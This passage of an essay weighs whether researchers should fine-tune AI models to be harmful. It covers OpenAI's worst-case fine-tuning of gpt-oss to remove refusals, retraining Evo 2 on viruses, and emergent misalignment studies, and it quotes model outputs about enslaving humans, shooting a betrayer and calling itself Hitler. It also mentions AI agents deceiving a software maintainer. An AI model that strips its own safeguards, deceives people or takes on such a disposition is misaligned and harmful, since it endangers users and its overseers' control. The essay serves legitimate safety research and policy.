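- On a new test of laboratory troubleshooting, gpt-oss was clearly better than its rivals, even before the harmful fine-tuning.

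Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already public. Their comparison probably overstates that addition, because they hadn't fine-tuned the other companies' models, and doing so would probably have raised those models' scores.

It also leaves out the total danger. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could together bring public models to the High level, even if each adds very little. That level was already close, since OpenAI had begun treating its ChatGPT Agent as High in biology that July.

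### Cybersecurity: almost no change

The version fine-tuned for hacking scored slightly higher on professional-level exercises, but the difference was within the margin of error and the model stayed below o3. On five simulated networks that were more realistic, every model scored 0 unless it received hints. Other methods of improving gpt-oss's performance added at most four percentage points.

The original model had never refused these exercises, so removing its refusals did not improve its results. It failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon, rather than because it lacked hacking knowledge. Wallace and colleagues estimate that it would need 367 attempts at each professional exercise to solve three-quarters of them. That many attempts would deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on somebody else's network, but the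 attacker could still make them on his own computer, for example when searching published code for weaknesses.

Fine-tuning gpt-oss for cybersecurity improved its performance only slightly, so OpenAI could have learned nearly as much from ordinary tests. But OpenAI couldn't have known that without trying the fine-tuning, and the result was useful evidence for the decision to release the model.

### Who checked the work

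OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI also asked outsiders for advice. METR (2025) examined the methods and results and made 17 recommendations, which went to the researchers and the advisory group. OpenAI's model card lists the recommendations the company adopted and those it did not.

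OpenAI limited METR to recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk and that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. Some limit of this kind is understandable because companies have deadlines, but an adversary with a copy of the weights can work on them for years.

OpenAI kept the harmful models. Both Wallace and colleagues and the model card say that the company is not releasing them, but this doesn't commit it to deleting them. It may have good reasons to keep them for a while, such as testing new safeguards. But the biology version would be more useful to a thief than an ordinary altered model, because OpenAI trained it partly on internal data that an outsider would struggle to collect. It would be reassuring to know who can still use it and for how long.

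### Self-assessment, money and time

The most obvious objection is that OpenAI evaluated its own model. It chose the hypothetical adversary, most of the tests and the threshold for what counted as too dangerous, and it had reasons to want the release to go ahead. If the results had been alarming, it could have cancelled the release without telling anyone why, so the public was more likely to hear about a reassuring result. Wallace and colleagues did publish some unfavorable findings, including the tests on which gpt-oss beat every other open-weight model. Outsiders can now repeat the experiment on the public weights, but too late to affect the release.

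A second objection is that a company's budget is a poor stand-in for an adversary's, since a government could spend far more than the hypothetical adversary. Wallace and colleagues also admit that they had fairly little training data and used simple tools. They didn't try to teach the model some hazardous biology that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. They offer some indirect evidence that this wouldn't have helped much. OpenAI's o4-mini was trained without the same reduction in biology data, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests once both models had stopped refusing, though the two may differ in other ways.

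In other respects, OpenAI was a stronger adversary than most real ones, because few criminals have its training methods or staff. The study probably overestimates what an ordinary criminal could do with gpt-oss and may underestimate what a government could do.

The result also becomes outdated as methods for getting more out of the same gpt-oss weights improve. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* says that fine-tuning biological models has historically taken time and skill, and AI agents that write code presumably reduce the need for both. So the worst case that OpenAI estimated in 2025 may already be too mild. However, the marginal risk of gpt-oss has probably fallen, because people can now download newer models such as Reflection AI's Beam. It would be more useful to know whether the developers of those models ran a similar test before releasing them.

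### What an academic could claim after the release

A university researcher who wanted to repeat the biology experiment in September 2025 couldn't have used OpenAI's best justification, because her findings could no longer have stopped the release. Her result might still have influenced later decisions, for example if other developers learned from it that a safeguard didn't work, or a government learned that companies' tests were too weak. If she couldn't name anybody who might act on the result, she would have had little reason to fine-tune the model.

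She would probably also have had worse security than OpenAI, because the model would have been on a shared university computer. The weaker security would hardly have mattered if she had only removed the refusals, but a version trained on scarce expert material would have been worth stealing.

If she had made gpt-oss dangerous on her smaller budget, she would have shown that it was cheap to do, but a failure would have been weak evidence about what an adversary with a million dollars could do. Her budget would have been quite realistic for studying ordinary fraud, since most fraudsters don't have a million dollars for computing either.

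An independent researcher's one advantage over OpenAI would have been that she had nothing to gain from the release. That is a good reason to let independent researchers fine-tune models before release, inside the developer's secure facilities, so that they don't have to store a dangerous model themselves. After release, removing a model's refusals for a private test seems easy to justify if somebody could use the results, but training it to be good at biological weapons does not, at least outside a facility built for that work.

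### Teaching Evo 2 about the viruses it had missed

In 2025, two outside teams did something similar with Evo 2, an open-weight model that reads and writes DNA sequences instead of text. Its developers had excluded from its training data viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals and plants, so that the public model would be bad at designing dangerous viruses. The teams tested whether further training could undo this.

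In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 harmful viruses that infect people, then measured how well it predicted the next letter in 12 viral genomes left out of its training. They used perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next letter. DNA has four letters, so random guessing scores about 4, and lower scores are better. Fine-tuning lowered Evo 2's perplexity from 3.83 to 3.55. A control version, fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria, scored 3.73, and the difference between the two fine-tuned versions was not statistically significant.

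Black and colleagues also tested how well the models could predict which mutations would help the virus behind Covid-19 escape people's immunity. The original Evo 2 did no better than chance (0.5). The fine-tuned model scored 0.59, so the retraining restored a little of the missing ability. But EVEscape, an existing tool built for this task, did much better, scoring 0.8.

The researchers redacted some details of their methods and will share their code only on reasonable request. They tested only Evo 2's predictions, not its ability to write new viral sequences, and say that future work should cover both. Testing that ability would be more informative, but it would also leave the researchers with new viral sequences, some of which might work.

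*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) compared Evo 2's predictions about mutations in human viruses with laboratory measurements. About 29 hours of fine-tuning on one high-end chip raised the correlation between the two from 0.034 to 0.164, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. That is still weak, but it is close to the result for a protein model whose developers hadn't removed such viruses from its training data.

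Wei and colleagues then got almost the same result without fine-tuning Evo 2. They trained a simple predictor on the model's internal activations, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.159 with the measurements, on a slightly different selection of mutations. This supports the evaluation-only norm, because they could have shown this weakness in the filtering without making an altered model. Researchers should probably try such methods first. But only fine-tuning could show how well training on some viruses carries over to others. It carried over easily between closely related species but much less between more distant groups, which suggests that developers need to leave whole families of viruses out of the training data, not just a few notorious ones.

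Unlike Black and colleagues, Wei and colleagues published their code. They argue that all their data and software were already public, so their study "does not expand the threat landscape". They underestimate the attention hazard, since a reader learns which approach worked. But the restored ability was so modest that publishing the code and withholding it both seem defensible.

Neither team could make Evo 2 safer after its release, but their question is still useful to people building new models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that leaving viral proteins and their relatives out of the training data makes protein models worse at viruses but not at other proteins. It also measures how much of the lost ability fine-tuning would restore. It reports that strict filtering is the hardest to undo of the safeguards developers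 have tried on open-weight models, and that reversing it takes orders of magnitude more computing than reversing safeguards added after the main training. The Evo 2 results are therefore a reason to filter more thoroughly and add other protections.

The developer is still in the best position to run this kind of test. *The time window before biological AI spreads* argues that evaluations done before a biological model becomes widely available should account for what the model could learn from additional data. OpenAI tried to estimate something similar for gpt-oss.

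### What the EU code asks for

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) came out less than a month before gpt-oss. The European Commission describes the code as a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act, and says the safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies that sign the code must analyse risks with rigorous methods, including simulations and adversarial testing. They must also decide whether the risks are acceptable, with a margin for safety, before going ahead with a model. A test of an open-weight model hardly seems adversarial if the tester never tried to remove the model's refusals, since many adversaries would do that first. A developer wouldn't always have to repeat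 OpenAI's whole experiment. If a model with no refusals and a good set of tools is still far below the danger level, making a version with specialised training in biology may not be worth the risk.

According to Kris Yotam's wiki, the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test their models. A company is exempt if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. The first exemption could be a problem for open-weight models, because two models that look equally safe while they refuse harmful requests may differ greatly once someone fine-tunes them. A company that claims this exemption should therefore compare the fine-tuned versions as well.

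## Emergent misalignment, a finding that required training a harmful model

Jan Betley, a researcher at the nonprofit Truthful AI, and his colleagues trained a chatbot to write computer code with security flaws. They weren't trying to make it more dangerous, as OpenAI was with gpt-oss, but it also began giving alarming answers to questions unrelated to code. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that when a researcher asked for three philosophical thoughts, the chatbot replied that AIs should rule the world and enslave humans. Betley called the discovery "totally accidental".

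He and his colleagues published the result in February 2025, and *Nature* published a later version in January 2026. They call the effect emergent misalignment. A misaligned model behaves in ways its developers and users don't want, and this misalignment emerged from training on a narrow, seemingly unrelated task. They would not have trained the model under the evaluation-only norm, and it is hard to see how anyone could have made the discovery without training it.

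### Flawed code, sound code and code for a class

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for ordinary programming help and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. According to Nature Asia, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, which the original rarely did. It also gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, while the original gave none.

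*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the 20% figure comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions they had registered in advance, the rate was 6%. That is probably a fairer estimate of how often the model misbehaves, though it is still high for a model that had only learned to write bad code.

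Betley and colleagues also trained two other versions for comparison. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe the three training sets:

| Training set | What the user asks for | What the assistant writes | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Help with a program | Flawed code, with no warning | Yes |
| Secure | Help with a program | Sound code | No |
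| Educational | Flawed code, for a legitimate purpose such as teaching | The same flawed code | No |

The educational set is the most informative comparison because it contains the same code as the insecure set. If flawed code were enough to cause the misalignment, both versions should have become misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggested that the user's reason for requesting the code explains the difference. An assistant that gives flawed code to a teacher who asked for it is being helpful, while one that gives it to an unsuspecting user looks malicious. Training on the second kind of example may teach the model to be malicious in general.

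*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found that the secure and insecure sets share less than 5% of their requests, although Dubiński and colleagues say the requests are the same. Some of the difference between those two versions could therefore come from the requests, though ordinary coding questions seem unlikely to make a model misaligned.

### What a tester of released models would have missed

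Suppose the fraud researcher suspects that training a model to write scam letters makes it dishonest about other things. She downloads a scam-writing model that somebody has uploaded, and it lies about history and medicine. But an uploaded model comes without a control group, so she can't tell whether training on scam letters caused the lying.

To find out, she needs several copies of one model. She would train one copy on scam letters, another on honest letters, and perhaps another on scam letters that the user requests for a fraud-awareness course. Then she could calculate:

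effect of the scam letters = misaligned rate after scam letters − misaligned rate after honest letters

She can measure only the first rate with the uploaded model. She can't use the original model's rate as the second, because she would then attribute to the scam letters some misalignment that any fine-tuning can cause. Schreiber and Goldstein found that even training on secure code makes models somewhat less aligned.

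One alternative is to leave a released model unaltered, put examples of bad behaviour in its prompt, and see whether its other answers change. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an experiment of this kind, in which examples of bad medical or security advice produced misaligned answers between 2% and 17% of the time, while examples of insecure code produced none. So if Betley and colleagues had used this method with their insecure code, they would have found no misaligned answers.

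### Misalignment that the standard questions don't detect

Dubiński and colleagues later found that the educational training set can also cause misalignment. They used it to train GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model, which gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when they reworded the questions to resemble the training examples, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. A version trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with either wording. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, with rates of 0.3% to 0.4%, so the original comparison still mostly holds for that model.

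*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports a similar result. Models trained on the educational set write insecure code about as often as those trained on the insecure set, and they sometimes give misaligned answers when the prompt mentions a cybersecurity class. A legitimate reason in the training data therefore seems to limit the misbehaviour to certain contexts without fully preventing it.

Dubiński and colleagues saw the same pattern when they mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up a fifth of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time if it had to format them like code. Without that formatting requirement, the rate stayed below 0.4%, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture.

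This is a problem for anyone who tests only released models. A developer could accidentally include some bad examples in the training data, and the model could still pass every standard test. An outsider who hasn't seen that data doesn't know which cue to try. Dubiński and colleagues knew because they had chosen the bad examples.

### How widely the effect holds

Later experiments suggest that emergent misalignment is real but less common than the first results implied. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open-weight models on the insecure code. They tested the models with 240 unfinished sentences, including one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. A copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would "end the friendship", while the copy trained on insecure code described tracking the person down and shooting them.

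The researchers trained each model twice, with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance elements of training. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both very large models, became significantly more misaligned both times than copies trained on secure code. Three others did once. The misalignment usually appeared late, after the model had learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early would have prevented it while preserving at least 90% of what the model had learned.

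Early stopping worked less well when the training material was closer to the misbehaviour being tested. Schreiber and Goldstein also trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, and all of them became more misaligned on the unfinished sentences. Some of those sentences were about safety and harm, so the test partly measured what the models had been taught directly.

Domingues and colleagues tried to separate such direct effects from real emergence. They trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets, producing 104 adaptors, and tested eight kinds of misbehaviour, leaving out questions on the subject of the training. They also trained matching copies on harmless answers, which showed almost no effect. For each kind of misbehaviour, they calculated

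shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives people in 20% of tests before training and 40% afterwards, the shift is (0.4 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.25, or a quarter of the way from its original score to the worst possible score.

The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B, but only 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, the two newest models. Newer models may still be susceptible. Domingues and colleagues suspect that Qwen3.8's unusual design kept the adaptor from modifying much of the model.

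The choice of questions also matters. Across the eight models, training on the insecure code produced an average rate of 0.00 on Betley's original eight questions but a shift of 0.18 towards discrimination on the new tests. Someone who repeated only the original test on these models could easily have concluded that the training had no effect.

Developers can learn from these studies when to check a fine-tuned model and when to stop training. But the researchers had to train many more models on harmful data than Betley and colleagues did, partly to show that the danger was less widespread. That seems reasonable if the models stay private, because most of them were weak and the alternative was to rely on a result from a few models and eight hand-picked questions.

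### What the researchers released

Betley and colleagues released their training sets. Dubiński and colleagues reused three of them unchanged, and Domingues and colleagues included them in a collection of 49 datasets from this area of research. OpenAI keeps the weights of the misaligned GPT-4o, so other researchers couldn't download it and had to train their own models.

Later in 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues made this easier with *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned models on bad advice about subjects such as medicine, finance and extreme sports, and found that even the smallest kind of LoRA adaptor could produce the effect. Their Hugging Face page, Model Organisms for EM, lists 38 models, so researchers can study the same ones.

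Turner and colleagues protected the training data with a password to deter scraping, according to *em bad medical narrow*, the documentation for a model that somebody else later trained on the bad medical advice. An automated collector that copies the locked file can't read the advice, so it is less likely to end up in the training data of an ordinary chatbot. This is a stronger precaution than a canary string, which works only if a developer searches for it.

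People have used these releases to test remedies, improve measurements and look for the cause. Domingues and colleagues describe work by Soligo and others that links the misalignment to a few patterns in a model's activations, which researchers can strengthen or weaken. The cause is still disputed. Another project, *sdf_can_detangle_em*, trained adaptors on the risky financial advice to test whether earlier training on synthetic documents changes the effect. Its documentation states that some of the adaptors are intentionally misaligned and should not be deployed.

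The case for releasing the data is strong. Because it was public, Schreiber and Goldstein, who had no part in the original study, were able to test the effect on a dozen more models, and Dubiński and colleagues were able to find the weakness in the educational comparison. If Betley and colleagues had kept everything private, outsiders would have had to recreate the training sets, and nobody could have told whether a different result came from the model or the data.

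The most plausible misuse of the insecure-code set is training a programming assistant to secretly insert vulnerabilities into its users' software. But a capable attacker could produce similar data without the set, so it probably adds little risk. *em unsafe diy narrow* suggests how little work this takes. Its makers reused a published prompt from emergent misalignment research, changed the subject to home repairs, and had a commercial model generate 6,000 examples of dangerous advice. They published the examples with gated access.

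That case also shows a drawback of releasing the method. The makers needed less skill because someone had already written the prompt, and the next person could choose a worse subject than home repairs. Publishing the training data with a password, and sharing the prompt for generating more of it only on request, would preserve most of the scientific value. Critics could still check the published results, but they would have to request the prompt before extending them to a new subject.

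Whether to publish the finished models is harder to judge. Anyone who wants a chatbot that gives bad medical advice can download one, and a "do not deploy" label won't stop them. But such a model has few obvious uses, even for a criminal, and researchers need the weights to study its internal workings. Publishing small models of this kind therefore seems defensible.

### Harmless data can weaken safety too

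The toxicity tests by Hawkins and colleagues cast doubt on whether researchers can avoid these problems by never training on harmful content. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) studied the problem more systematically in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*.

One study fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. It used 14,624 examples from each collection, in versions that contained no safety-related questions. It repeated each training run with five random seeds and saved the model at five points. Together with a further experiment, this produced 150 saved models, which were tested on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests. Each model's score was the share of requests it fulfilled.

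All four combinations of model and collection became substantially more willing to fulfil unsafe requests. The results also varied a good deal by chance. Two Llama models trained with the same data and settings but different random seeds scored 0.73 and 0.82, a difference of about 40 requests out of 440. Even a single saved model responded inconsistently to a request for abuse of Asian students, scolding the user on one occasion and producing racist remarks on another.

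In a further experiment, Fraser and colleagues kept the questions but trained Llama on answers it had written itself. Its safety declined much less, which suggests that new material, even when harmless, causes most of the decline, rather than the process of fine-tuning.

OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini was an exception, as its harm score fell after fine-tuning. Fraser and colleagues attribute this to extra safeguards in OpenAI's service, but they couldn't see what those were, so they could say little about the effect of the fine-tuning itself. OpenAI also flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of ten questions in the benchmark, and they had to finish the tests without those questions. This is a small example of the problem that a safe harbour for researchers is meant to solve.

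Because results vary between seeds, a researcher who trains one model and reports one number may have made a less safe model and learned very little. Training five gives a more reliable result but leaves her with five such models to look after. Fraser and colleagues recommend repeated runs anyway, and this seems right, because an unreliable experiment is a poor justification for making even one harmful model. Domingues and colleagues trained each of their 104 adaptors with a single seed, so small differences in their ranking deserve little weight.

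Training examples that are harmless individually can also be harmful in combination. Dubiński and colleagues revisited an experiment in which researchers had trained GPT-4.1 on about 3,000 ordinary examples mixed with 90 innocuous answers to personal questions, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, all of which fit the life of Adolf Hitler. When a prompt used the same formatting as the 90 answers, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time and gave misaligned answers to 11% of the standard questions. A reviewer who read the 90 answers individually would have had no reason to object. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include several Anthropic researchers, reports that training on material that isn't itself harmful can also increase a model's harmful capabilities.

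A ban on harmful training data would therefore allow the Hitler model and all of Fraser's models and forbid the educational set, which is full of flawed code but left GPT-4o almost free of misalignment. Researchers would do better to judge the trained model by testing every fine-tuned model before sharing it, including those trained only on harmless data.

### The comparison with gain-of-function research

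In gain-of-function research, biologists give a virus or other organism a new or stronger ability, such as spreading more easily, to learn how this might happen in nature. Critics fear that an accident could start the outbreak the research was meant to prevent. *Three types of model organism*, a post on an AI safety forum, says that deliberately building a misaligned AI "looks a bit like gain-of-function research", because researchers train directly for the property that worries them.

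The post doesn't apply the comparison to emergent misalignment, which it calls a "natural" model organism, meaning one that results when researchers make a plausible change to training and watch what happens. That is a fair description of Betley's accidental discovery, but it fits Turner and colleagues' work less well because they already knew about the effect and set out to produce it.

Anthropic researchers made an early case for such work in *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, arguing that researchers had almost no strong evidence about the failures they feared most, such as AI systems that trick their own training process, and should produce these failures in the laboratory. AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), an interview with an Anthropic researcher who does this work, also describes using such models to test whether the bad trait can be removed. It would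 be hard to test a way of removing emergent misalignment without a model that has it.

One reply to this comparison is that giving a weak model a bad trait adds little capability. Making a virus spread more easily makes it more dangerous, but giving a chatbot the goal of ruling the world doesn't make it more able to do so. Measurements by Domingues and colleagues support this. On tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, none of their eight models gained more than 1.3 percentage points on average, and two lost about six. The models' willingness to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons also changed less than any other behaviour. Another difference is that an escaped virus copies itself, whereas somebody has to download and run a small chatbot.

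The reply is much weaker for a model that is already capable, because such a model doesn't need new abilities to do damage if it has a bad disposition and access to real systems. The agents in AISI's test deceived a software maintainer although nobody had trained them to be malicious. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the largest models were the most susceptible to emergent misalignment, so the effect may be strongest in the models where it would matter most. Experiments on those models belong in a secure facility, and the results can be published without the weights. The reply also fails when researchers train for dangerous skills as well as a bad disposition, as OpenAI did in biology.

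Even a weak model can hurt people who trust it, for example by giving bad medical advice that someone follows. The hidden misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found increases this risk, because an uploader could offer a model that passes the usual tests and misbehaves only when a user's question resembles its training data.

Finally, a bad trait can outlast the weak model in which researchers first studied it. Researchers can use the same training sets on stronger models, as they did in the later experiments. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite research showing that misalignment can pass from one model to another through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Such transfer is the nearest equivalent to a laboratory leak. The password that Turner and colleagues used keeps scrapers away from their training data, but people can still generate text with the 38 published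 models.
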